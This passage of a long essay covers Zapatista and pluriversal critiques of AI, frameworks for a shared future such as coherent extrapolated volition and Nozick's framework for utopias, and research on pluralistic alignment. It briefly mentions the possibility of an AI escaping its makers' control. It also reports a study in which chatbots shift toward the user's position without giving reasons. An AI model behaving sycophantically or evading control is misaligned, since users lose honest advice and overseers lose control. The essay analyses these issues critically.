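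He returned to the subject in May, in the third part of a series, which Schools for Chiapas published in English as *III. Love and Heartbreak According to Artificial Intelligence*. A later part, The Captain's *VIII. Questions (and new emails to register)* (2026), first appeared on the EZLN's site, according to its translators. He signs these texts alone and jokes throughout, so they are better evidence of how a leading Zapatista thinks than of any policy the communities have agreed on.

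The Zapatistas' complaint about AI began with garbled transcripts of their workshop talks. One transcript turned a remark about an anarchist policeman and his son into one about an artist policeman and his stash. The people responsible proudly explained that they had used an AI program that cost 20 dollars a month. This part of the complaint will date quickly because transcription keeps improving.

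The main argument doesn't depend on errors. The Captain imagines a student who has to read *Don Quixote*, learns online that it has about 1,424 pages and takes about 27 hours to read, decides that's too long, and asks an AI for a summary. The AI replies that Quixote is the universal symbol of idealism, which is what most people would say, including most who have never opened the book. The Captain checks the small print and finds that the answer came from YouTube.

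He draws two conclusions, the first about laziness. He thinks each offer to save people effort hides an attempt to replace them, and that they give up thinking, along with the reading, writing, debating and composing in which they do it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates reports a similar complaint that writing would weaken memory, and few people now wish that nobody had invented it. But the reader of a book still has to work out what it means. A summary is meant to do that for the reader too, so the comparison with writing is only partly reassuring.

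His other conclusion is that AI treats what is popular as reliable, so that love, art and politics all come to follow the majority. He adds that AI shapes the majority it is supposed to reflect. A system recommends what people liked before, more people then see and like it, and those likes count as fresh evidence of what people want. His examples of people this loop would leave out are those whose loves differ from the norm, indigenous peoples outside government control, and the mothers who search for Mexico's disappeared. He imagines an AI advising a government to be photographed with the pop group BTS and to avoid the mothers.

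The Captain's description of the technology is rough. Popularity affects search results and the text that models learn from, but developers also train models to weigh sources and to disagree. Researchers can measure whether AI output is making people more alike, but the Captain offers only anecdotes. His political point still holds. The 1996 slogan was a demand for room for many worlds, and a system that gave each person the answer most people would accept could be accurate about the majority and still leave no room for anyone else.

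He does not oppose machines, however. The series takes its title from a tractor, and he is delighted by it in Schools for Chiapas' *A Tractor in Common and the Case of the Crazy Parakeet*. The tractor had been falling apart in a shed for years before Zapatista drivers repaired it and took it to land that belongs "to everyone and to no one". Growers there now combine inherited knowledge with applied science. They have sprinklers and no longer need to burn the fields before planting. The Captain asks what will happen when there is no fuel, or no tractor. Subcomandante Moisés answers that they are also learning from their grandparents, who made do with what they had.

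The community holds the tractor in common, can repair it without outside help, and keeps the skills to live without it. These three conditions suggest a test for other machines, and a chatbot subscription meets none of them.

### Refusing, redirecting and building

Critics of AI often treat three demands as one. The first is to refuse AI, which means keeping it out of one's life or off one's land. The second is to redirect it, which means using other people's systems for purposes their makers did not choose. The third is for a community to build its own system and decide what it is for and who controls it. All three come up within a few minutes of each other in de la Cadena's conversation with Escobar.

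The refusal they have in mind is mostly about land. De la Cadena wants people to resist AI's destructive use of resources, and says AI exploits territories as colonial mining did, but with far more power. Escobar agrees that thinking differently about technology will not be enough, and calls for concrete struggles against the industry's use of water and energy. The dispute is like the one over Ausangate, with a data centre in place of the mine. The case for a local veto is just as good here, and it doesn't depend on whether machines can think. However, a veto over a site would not keep AI off the villagers' phones, nor would giving up chatbots stop a data centre from draining a river.

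De la Cadena also proposes looking for what AI itself offers for use against AI, an idea she calls counterintuitive. Escobar asks how people could "pluriversalise" technologies so that worlds outside the dominant one stay viable and politically relevant. His examples are artists and young people who adapt the tools to their own ends, and the Generation Z protest movements in Kenya, Morocco, Madagascar and Nepal, which organised through phones and networks and helped to bring down several governments. He admits that the Arab Spring used similar means and did not always produce what the movements wanted. These cases show that people can turn a company's product against the powerful, but they involve phones and social networks, so we can infer little from them about systems that draft arguments as well as transmit them.

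If AI expresses a calculating way of being, it is hard to see how anyone could redirect it. Ontological design suggests an answer, because a tool built for other purposes might shape people differently. Escobar could then say that he objects to AI as a small group of companies now makes it, not to every program that learns from data. That claim would be more modest than the one from Cali and easier to defend.

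Neither of them describes what it would take to build. Escobar reports that at a workshop in his Cauca valley project, an activist from a black community in Suárez said that until the community had legal title to its territory, all the fine talk about a new relation with the land would achieve nothing. De la Cadena replied that people who are not simply modern still demand access to modern things, including rights. The same could hold for AI, because a company that owns the model, the data and the servers can change the terms at any time, however much a community talks about its own way of knowing. Models with freely downloadable weights ease this problem, since a group can keep a copy and run it on its own machines, although, as with the tractor, somebody else still built it.

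### Two projects

Helm, Bella, Koch and colleagues (2024) note in *Diversity and language technology* that language technology serves only about three percent of the world's languages. The usual remedy is to extend existing systems to more languages. They argue that this can carry over a hidden preference, which they call language modelling bias, because the systems' design suits some languages better than others.

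English has one everyday word for "brother", while Hungarian has separate words for an older and a younger one. If engineers build a multilingual dictionary around English concepts, both Hungarian words go under a single entry and the distinction is lost. Adding more Hungarian data will not restore it, because the dictionary's structure has no place for it. Helm and colleagues present an alternative, the LiveLanguage initiative, in which researchers work with speakers of under-served languages to build word collections that can record such differences. Their analysis is stronger evidence that the bias exists than that the initiative has given speakers more power.

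For *Towards Culturally-Appropriate Conversational AI for Health in the Majority World*, Peters, Espinoza, da Re and colleagues (2025) held participatory workshops with citizens and professionals in Latin America. They asked where digital health tools clash with local life, what people there think of health chatbots, and how designers could do better. Participants saw culture as tied to money, politics, geography and local logistics. For example, a chatbot might use perfect regional Spanish and still tell a patient to see a specialist who is a day's bus ride away.

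From this, Peters and colleagues developed a framework for "pluriversal" conversational AI in health, and suggested that such systems may need more relationality and tolerance, not only more data. Workshops of this kind are good at finding problems that a designer abroad would not have thought of, but they can't show how common those problems are or whether a chatbot that followed the framework would make anyone healthier.

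Both projects try to redirect AI. LiveLanguage also involves some building, because speakers help make the resource, but university researchers started it and set its method. The health study produced a framework rather than a system that a community could run. Neither project is a refusal of AI, and a workshop on improving a chatbot gives participants little chance to decide against having one.

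### What they say about superintelligence

These writers say very little about superintelligence. For the Captain, the issue is that people become lazy and follow the majority's algorithm towards a precipice, not that AI might turn against its creator. He gives that possibility one clause, adding in brackets "Skynet on the near horizon", after the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He doesn't call a rebellious machine impossible, and he even places it nearby. But he thinks that people who watch for it will miss what is already happening to them.

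Javier Hernández Alpízar, a columnist on a pro-Zapatista blog, is more dismissive. In *La IA y la defensa del trabajo humano* (2026), he discusses warnings from a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, echoed by the heads of the big technology companies, that they have created a monster. He calls this a transparent case of commodity fetishism, Karl Marx's term for treating a product of human labour as if it had powers of its own. He also recalls Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui telling a crowd in Mexico City that technology is today's greatest fetish. Calling AI a monster does draw attention away from the people who own and profit from it. But a steam boiler is also a product of labour with an owner, and it can still explode. Whether an AI system can escape its makers' control depends on how the system behaves, not on why people tell stories about monsters.

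In their conversation, Escobar and de la Cadena discuss AI as an industry, a drain on water and energy, and an influence on how people think and desire. At Cuenca, Escobar attacked the promise of infinite progress and abundance, comparing it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. This is an objection to wanting such a future and has no bearing on whether anyone could build the machine meant to deliver it.

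The omission matters because the three demands are about which people should control AI, and so depend on people remaining in control of it. If a system could act against whoever owned it, changing the owner would protect nobody, and a model that a village built for itself could be as dangerous as a company's. Solving that problem would still not satisfy the Captain, because his student could have an AI that never disobeyed anyone and still not read *Don Quixote*.

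## The case for one shared future with room for difference

Many people who expect superintelligence start from the problem that a few early decisions about it could bind everyone, including a village that wants nothing to do with it. Escobar and the Captain leave this problem aside. If peoples don't make those decisions jointly, whoever builds superintelligence first may decide for all of them, and each people may not get to go its own way. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, extend the worry from extinction to values, institutions and distributions of power, which could also become fixed early on.

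The more careful advocates of a joint decision argue that nobody alive today, themselves included, knows enough about how people should live to fix the future according to their own values. Their reason is that every generation has been sure of things its descendants found appalling. On this view, humanity needs to share a procedure for finding out how to live, or some ground rules that let people try different answers.

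### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligence if they could reliably give it any goal. He thought they had no right to answer for everyone. He also distrusted lists of moral principles, because a machine that followed one would ignore whatever the list's writers forgot. He proposed that the machine work out what people would want under better conditions and act on that.

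Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B. A superintelligence would extend this reasoning to everyone alive by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the superintelligence should go by the person Fred wishes he were and leave the murder out of his volition. People form their values together, so the superintelligence also has to model how they would influence one another.

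The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people whose wishes are predictable and free of self-contradiction, with no strong disagreement from others. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60 percent. He also wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Under such a rule, the people around Ausangate might have a better chance of stopping a mine than in a national referendum, though a few thousand people would still count for little against billions.

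Where people would still disagree, the machine should leave options open and wait for them to decide. If their wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely and visibly rather than guess.

Yudkowsky meant this as a first step, not a permanent government. The machine would begin by working out what procedure people would want it to follow, and the answer might be a constitution, a different machine or no machine. He considered granting each person their own wish from the start, but rejected the idea because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one and not back. He himself hoped for a future with a few background rules that anyone could learn, and no machine arranging the details of people's lives.

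In the same paper, however, he took back part of the protection for minorities. He called his rules about coherence provisional and suggested that the whole procedure might have to be rewritten without compromise if agreement was strong enough, because otherwise the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to improve. A people who relied on those rules could therefore lose them just when nearly everyone else agreed.

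"Knew more" is also a harder condition than it appears in the example of Fred's boxes. Nazario Turpo believed that Ausangate might kill people if a mine opened there. If the machine's model of the place contains only rock and ice, it will remove that belief from the extrapolated Nazario before counting his wishes. Yudkowsky could answer that if the mountain does respond, a machine that knew more would find out. This is close to Graeber's view that there is one reality and anyone can be wrong about it, except that here a machine decides who is wrong. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop it. But he also saw that someone from 1800 shown the world of 2000 might have vetoed much that people now value.

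### Safety first, then a long argument

The philosopher Toby Ord wants people to do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity should first reach existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction or any other permanent ruin is low and stays low. Surviving one crisis is not enough. Ord put the risk for the coming century at about one in six, and a civilisation that faced that risk every century would have only a 16 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

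The long reflection would come next. William MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes it as a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, now treats it as one version of a viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Lost travellers may not know where they should end up, but they can still climb to higher ground and look around. For a society, the equivalent might be a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and a wide range of futures still open.

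In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib doubt that a free society could pause for such a long reflection. They point out that an economy growing at 3 percent a year is roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. People who wanted to reflect for two centuries before the world changed would have to stop economic growth, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If the reflection is meant to continue alongside growth, Goldstein and Salib can't see how it differs from the debate liberal societies have been having for centuries.

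They also consider handing the job to a superintelligence, which might do millions of years of thinking in an hour. If people found its conclusions alien, either someone would have to force them to obey, or the machine would have to persuade them and might fail. The same choice would arise under Yudkowsky's proposal.

The arithmetic is a good argument against freezing everything, but a weaker one against delaying a few irreversible steps. People could let their economies grow and still wait before dividing up other star systems. Such a delay, however, needs an authority that can stop those who won't wait, and it leaves open who takes part in the debate. A people who already know how they want to live may see no reason to debate the question with the rest of humanity.

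### How a good future could still fall short

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a numerical example to argue that people should look beyond survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and the future it gets if it does will be worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 2 percent of the best future's value (20 percent of 10 percent). Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would add 72 percent, or 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. The result depends heavily on the 10 percent, which is harder to estimate than the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

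To explain why it might be so low, MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they like without harming others. War has ended and nature has recovered. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even this society could lose most of its potential value through one mistake its members might never notice. They might own conscious digital beings as property, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives.

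In one model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. Six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02, so a single failure removes almost all the value. If the factors were added instead, the same failure would do little damage. The case for multiplying them rests largely on analogies, such as a person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain.

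The scale also works only if any two futures can be ranked, because Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Somebody who refuses to rank a Maya village against a galaxy of digital minds can't place them on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that they mostly leave out views that reject such rankings, and they don't call those views unreasonable. Pluriversal thinkers want many worlds without a common measure, so the argument that most futures fall far short has little force against their view.

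If the target really is small, even wiser people may not all come to aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two writers, gives reasons for this doubt. People now agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values understanding can both support vaccination, but once they can redesign minds, they will want different minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

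This makes Yudkowsky's kind of coherence seem unlikely, except perhaps about what to prevent. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a compromise in which people who never agree can each get most of what they want.

### One framework, many communities

The proposal nearest to "a world where many worlds fit" predates the slogan and comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asked readers to think of one society that would be ideal for Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, among others. He concluded that utopia could only be a framework for many utopias. People could found, join and leave communities, but nobody could impose their own vision on the rest. The framework is libertarian, but the communities within it need not be. A community could ban private property or require everyone to pray, as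 long as its members had joined voluntarily.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In this thought experiment, a wizard reveals an uncharted chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservatives start towns where everyone goes to the same church, and dieters start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. A united government, UniGov, stops the communities from invading or otherwise damaging one another, for example through carbon emissions. It also protects each community from outside media that its members don't want.

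UniGov's main task is to protect children, who never chose their community. Alexander imagines a conservative Christian colony where a daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop her. Every child also takes a class from a UniGov teacher about the other communities and how to reach them. UniGov has the only army, strict laws on child-rearing and a teacher in every town, so it is a larger government than Alexander suggests when he says it does very little.

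Goldstein and Salib sketch a version for the distant future, in which planets govern themselves within a hierarchy of federations. Wider federations have weaker requirements, and the widest has only the ground rules for peaceful relations. They expect markets and democratic institutions to hold the hierarchy together, so their version builds in more of a particular way of life than Nozick's framework does.

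### What each side can get from a division

None of this explains why a powerful group that might be able to take everything would accept a framework instead. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a reason in an idea he called Paretotopia. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argued that advanced AI could increase wealth so much that nearly everyone would gain more from sharing the increase safely than from fighting over it.

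Suppose a group holds half of today's wealth, and its satisfaction rises by one point whenever its wealth grows tenfold. Seizing the other half would add 0.3 points. Keeping a half share while total wealth grows a thousandfold would add 3 points, so a fight that put that growth at risk would be a bad bet.

The argument depends on groups valuing each additional unit of wealth less than the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this assumption may fail for the very rich, because once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they will spend mostly on things they can never get enough of, such as copies of themselves or shrines in their own honour.

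A second source of agreement remains even then, because groups can want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people with fairly ordinary values keeping the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. To see the gains on a smaller scale, suppose there are 1,000 regions of equal size, on Earth and beyond. Valley people put 95 of their 100 points on governing their homeland, which is one region, and spread the other 5 evenly over the rest. Expanders care only about total resources, so they value every region at a tenth of a point.

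| Arrangement | Valley people | Expanders |
|---|---|---|
| Each side takes half of every region | 50 | 50 |
| They fight for everything, and the expanders have a 90 percent chance of winning | 10 | 90 |
| The valley people keep their homeland and the expanders take the rest | 95 | 99.9 |

The division is better for both sides than the other arrangements, even without counting the damage from a war. Neither side has to persuade the other of anything, and the valley people don't have to explain what their homeland is. But the table also shows that the valley people are vulnerable. If the expanders were certain to win without losses, taking the homeland would gain them a tenth of a point, and self-interest would give them no reason to leave it alone. Very little goodwill would be enough to protect the valley people, but it would have to come from something other than this calculation.

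If both groups put 95 points on the same region, whichever group holds it gets at least 95 and the other gets at most 5. Similar values can make this conflict worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both care most about worship but follow different deities. Each could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

Two groups of expanders would also have trouble, since each region that one gains is a region the other loses. Goldstein and Salib object that such groups can still trade. If one specialised in propulsion and the other in computing, together they could reach resources that neither would have reached alone. They are right that both would gain. If the total grew from 1,000 regions to 1,100, an equal split would give each side 550 instead of 500. But each would still have only half of what it wanted, so such trade does not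 restore the near-complete satisfaction in the table.

The hardest failures come when one group objects to how another lives. Suppose the expanders keep conscious digital servants, and the valley people lose 50 points from knowing that this happens anywhere. The division is then worth 45 points to them instead of 95. Even if the servants are worth only 2 points to the expanders, the valley people can't trade for a ban, because they hold only their homeland, which the expanders value at a tenth of a point. If the division had also given them 30 other regions, together worth 3 points to the expanders, they could trade those for a ban and both sides would gain. However, the prospect of such trades gives other groups a reason to start something cruel so that they can demand something in return for stopping. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that threats of this sort, if groups carried them out, could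 destroy most of the value of a future built on bargaining. Voting is also dangerous, because a majority can ban something that it barely cares about but a minority values above everything else.

Some disagreements are about what kind of beings should exist. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor contrasts people who want humanity to stay much as it is with people who think a great future must belong to radically different successors. The two sides might divide space between them, but only if the first group can accept successors who live elsewhere and may become far more powerful.

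### Whether the framework is one more world

A pluriversal critic can object that all these schemes begin by assuming that the world is made of individuals with preferences, who can leave one community for another, and resources that people can divide and trade. De la Cadena's *ayllu* does not fit this well, because its members count themselves as part of the place and cannot exchange it for another. Alexander's airlift could take a young woman away from Ausangate, but if a mine destroys the mountain, the *ayllu* cannot start again on another island.

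The division example makes a similar assumption when it assigns 95 points to a homeland. Points imply a price, so people who hold that their land is not for sale at any price concede part of the argument by assigning any points. These examples also rely on empty space, since Alexander's wizard supplies uninhabited islands and Moorhouse and MacAskill have galaxies to hand out. On Earth, a company that agrees to spare one mountain and dig elsewhere often moves to a mountain that belongs to someone else.

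The objection is hardest to escape in UniGov's compulsory class, which teaches every child in the archipelago a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world". A teacher at the foot of Ausangate would have to say whether the mountain can get angry. If she says that its anger is a local belief, she teaches the one-world world.

Defenders can reply that a framework built from individuals does not force anyone to live individualistically. A community can hold its land in common, permanently forbid its sale, and give a mountain standing in its own courts. The growers who share the Zapatista tractor could do so under Nozick's rules. Defenders can also justify starting from individuals because communities contain dissenters, like the sceptics Graeber met in Madagascar. If dissenters have no right to leave, the community's stated views may be only those of the people able to speak for it.

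Defenders of a shared future can add that pluriversal thinkers also need a common framework, at least to bind the mining company. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no starting point is neutral, and wrote that the choice to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He wanted a procedure that could correct its own starting point, for instance by extending citizenship to chimpanzees. In principle it could also extend citizenship to mountains, but whether it did would depend on the wishes of the humans alive at the start.

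The reply shows that such a framework could shelter many ways of life, but the framework still isn't neutral, because the right to leave protects a dissenter far better than it protects a people tied to one place. A fairer version would keep that right for every person and also give a people the right to refuse the destruction of its territory. No individual member could sell this second right, and the people would not have to prove what the land is or name a price for it. This comes close to what the Zapatistas sought at San Andrés.

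## The case for building many values into AI systems

Even if villagers had a legal right to refuse a mine, that right would not govern what a chatbot tells them when they ask whether to refuse it. Hundreds of millions of people now consult a handful of chatbots, each trained by a company to answer in a particular way. Most researchers in pluralistic alignment take this arrangement as given and want each system to represent or serve many values instead of a single average. Their case begins with a flaw in the usual training method. When a modest majority of the people who rate answers prefer one kind of answer, the trained system can end up giving that kind almost every time.

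### How a majority becomes nearly everyone

Suppose the villagers' chatbot could give two answers. Answer A advises taking the jobs and negotiating safeguards, and answer B advises refusing the mine. The developer shows both to a large group of raters, and 60 percent prefer A.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard alignment method, uses raters' choices. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that scores answers to match those choices. If r stands for an answer's score, the usual formula makes the share of raters who prefer A equal to e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the gap between the two scores has to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At this stage the minority preference is still recorded, because the 40 percent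 who preferred B can be calculated from the gap.

The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. If they did only this, it would always give answer A, even if just 51 percent of raters had preferred A. They therefore subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the starting model. At the best trade-off, the odds of A are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the odds of A become 1.5^(1/β).

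| Penalty weight β | Share of A if the starting model gave it 50 percent of the time | Share of A if the starting model gave it 20 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

In general, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only when the starting model is even and β is 1, and Xiao and colleagues point out that real starting models are not even. A light penalty nearly eliminates the minority's answer, while a heavy one preserves whatever the starting model favoured, which may be what most raters rejected. If the starting model never gives an answer, no reward score can make the trained model give it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". It can happen even with a perfect reward model, so recruiting a more diverse group of raters would not prevent it.

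One proposal is to replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, set so that a model scores best when its answers match the split among raters. In tests on two small, older models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch by 29 and 41 percent compared with standard training.

Early measurements suggested that alignment training narrows models' answers. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of real populations, on a scale where 0 means identical. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after. The distance also grew for almost all the other models they tested.

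*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a more charitable explanation of the lost variety. It reports that much of what disappears is irrelevant or unhelpful, and that trained models tend to combine several answers into one longer one. The villagers' chatbot might then explain the cases for and against the mine in the same reply, and the 98 percent in the table would no longer apply because the chatbot would not be choosing between them. The arithmetic matters more when a system has to give a short answer or take an action.

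### Three ways to keep the minority's answer

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralism that developers could aim for. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of positions the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Each villager would get both A and B, no matter how the raters had split.

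Steerable pluralism means a model can answer faithfully from a perspective someone specifies. A villager who says pasture matters more to her than wages would get a well-argued version of B, even though most raters preferred A.

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a particular population would. In 100 conversations about the mine, it would recommend A about 60 times and B about 40. This suits a researcher who wants to test a survey before paying for real respondents. It would be a strange way to advise a village, because neighbours with the same question would get opposite recommendations by chance, and none of them would learn that people disagree.

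Each of these aims depends on a decision that ratings can't settle. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask who decides what is reasonable, and whether a model should match all users, a local community, experts or a marginalised group. If the 60 percent came mostly from city dwellers, a poll of the herders near the mine might give the opposite result. On steering, Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose which perspectives a model may adopt, and that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes.

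Where a developer draws the boundary of the reasonable affects whether a chatbot would mention Nazario Turpo's warning that Ausangate might kill people. Few raters outside the region would believe it, so the developer might leave it out. If the developer included it, the chatbot would probably write that "some villagers believe" the mountain is dangerous. De la Cadena objected when officials treated the warning this way.

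Developers can build a model that offers many views in several ways. One system, Modular Pluralism, consults separate models that represent different communities, and another model summarises the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to do this by itself. In either case, reweighting the parts afterwards cannot recover a perspective that none of them contained, as Wu and Bodhwani point out in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

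### Asking more people

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues tried to widen the group whose judgments count by creating the PRISM dataset. They recorded which AI outputs about 1,500 English speakers preferred and linked each person's feedback to a profile. Researchers could then see who had preferred which answer, whereas an ordinary dataset might show only the average. PRISM includes no guidance on how developers should use the disagreements it records.

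In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans helped write a "constitution", a list of principles that developers train a model to follow, as an alternative to the one that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had written. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, criticise the organisers for merging people's contributions into a single set of general principles, which left little room for conflicting views. They also object that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models, though it acknowledged that the public's list had little overlap with its own.

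*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies still centrally write the "constitutions" and "model specs" that set out how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI conceded in its 2022 paper on RLHF that nobody can align one system to everyone's preferences at once, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that developers have an "outsized role" in choosing the principles their systems follow.

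Meta made the most direct promise of pluralism in 2025, when it said it wanted its Llama 4 models to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not favour some views over others. This promise concerns the models' answers and gives nobody outside the company a say in what the sides are. Many disputes also have more than two sides.

### How well the methods work

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how many views chatbots cover. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the country's population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 contested questions, 45 of them from PRISM. Each participant wrote down their view on three questions and rated how well eight models' answers represented it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group people who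 agreed. They counted a model as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4.

On a question about gun control, this method found six distinct views. An answer that included only the most common view, held by about 61 percent, and a mixed position, held by about 5 percent, would cover two of the six and score 0.33. If views were weighted by how many people held them, the same answer would score 0.66.

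The eight models averaged 0.39 out of 1 on the unweighted measure. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight represented it raised the score only to 0.69. When the researchers weighted views by popularity, seven of the eight models did worse than an imaginary model that satisfied just the largest group on every question. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that training favors only the majority, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced the strongest of them, so newer models may score higher.

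Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study of political slant and found that people tended to see models that covered more views as more slanted. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but covering many views can conflict with appearing neutral. A bland centrist answer may offend nobody and still leave out most of what people think, so a developer could keep a promise not to favour anyone without representing many views.

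Models also cover fewer of the claims in a debate once a user has revealed a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found this by comparing models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, explain why an overall score can hide this. If 60 villagers tell the chatbot they favour the mine, 40 say they oppose it, and it agrees with every one of them, its answers match the village's opinions perfectly, but nobody has heard an argument from the other side.

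Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to point out disagreement and to change its position for a reason, not because the user insists. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o with fewer than 300 prompts in total. Both models tended to shift towards the user and seldom gave a good reason. The test was small, but the finding is plausible because people often reward agreement when they rate answers.

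Steering models with demographic labels has worked badly. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 freely downloadable models to judge how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were, and compared the results with more than 43,000 judgments by 971 people. Without any label, the models came closest to white, college-educated raters. Telling the models to answer as a person of a given gender, age, race or education moved their answers, on average, towards the real judgments of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two labels made it worse. It appeared only in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this training is part of the cause.

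In other tests, demographic labels had little effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a person's entire demographic identity in a prompt moved a model's survey answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably towards the group's real opinions. Race had the weakest effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes earlier attempts at such prompting that moved models somewhat towards a group's views without giving a representative picture of them.

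These failures involve demographic labels, which are poor guides to opinion. A model told to answer as "a university-educated Andean man" could not infer from that description that the mayor near Ausangate worried about both tourists and angry mountains. Evidence about a person's actual judgments may work better.

A model can match a whole population's overall views and still be badly wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one with 80 percent in favour of a proposal and the other with 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still produces the correct overall figure of 50 percent. A model can also come close to the real share of people choosing each answer while giving no weight to an answer that one person in ten would choose.

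In their survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani found some that measured whether a model covers the range of views in a general population, but none that did so for particular countries or for groups within them. If a model gave "the Malagasy view" of a hail charm and left out the sceptics whom Graeber met in Madagascar, no existing benchmark of this kind would detect the omission. Ghosh and colleagues add that most researchers evaluate plural systems with automated scores or expert judges, so little is known about what these systems do for the people who use them.

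### Who chooses the categories

Even if engineers solved all of these problems, a pluriversal critic could object that the villagers had no say in what the questions and answers were about. Rashid Mushkani, who studies AI and cities in Montreal, develops this objection in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026). Mushkani uses "ontological flattening" to mean turning contested, local meanings into a fixed technical category that the people affected cannot revise.

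Mushkani sets four conditions for flattening, and a system that rates the safety of streets from photographs can illustrate them. First, the original idea must be contested or tied to a place or history. "Safe" is contested when some residents feel safer with police nearby and others feel less safe. Second, the system must fix the idea in a restricted form, such as a score from 1 to 10. Third, disagreement and uncertainty must disappear in the process, for instance because engineers average the ratings. Fourth, the residents must lack any real power to challenge or change the category. Without this fourth condition, almost any use of a number would count as flattening.

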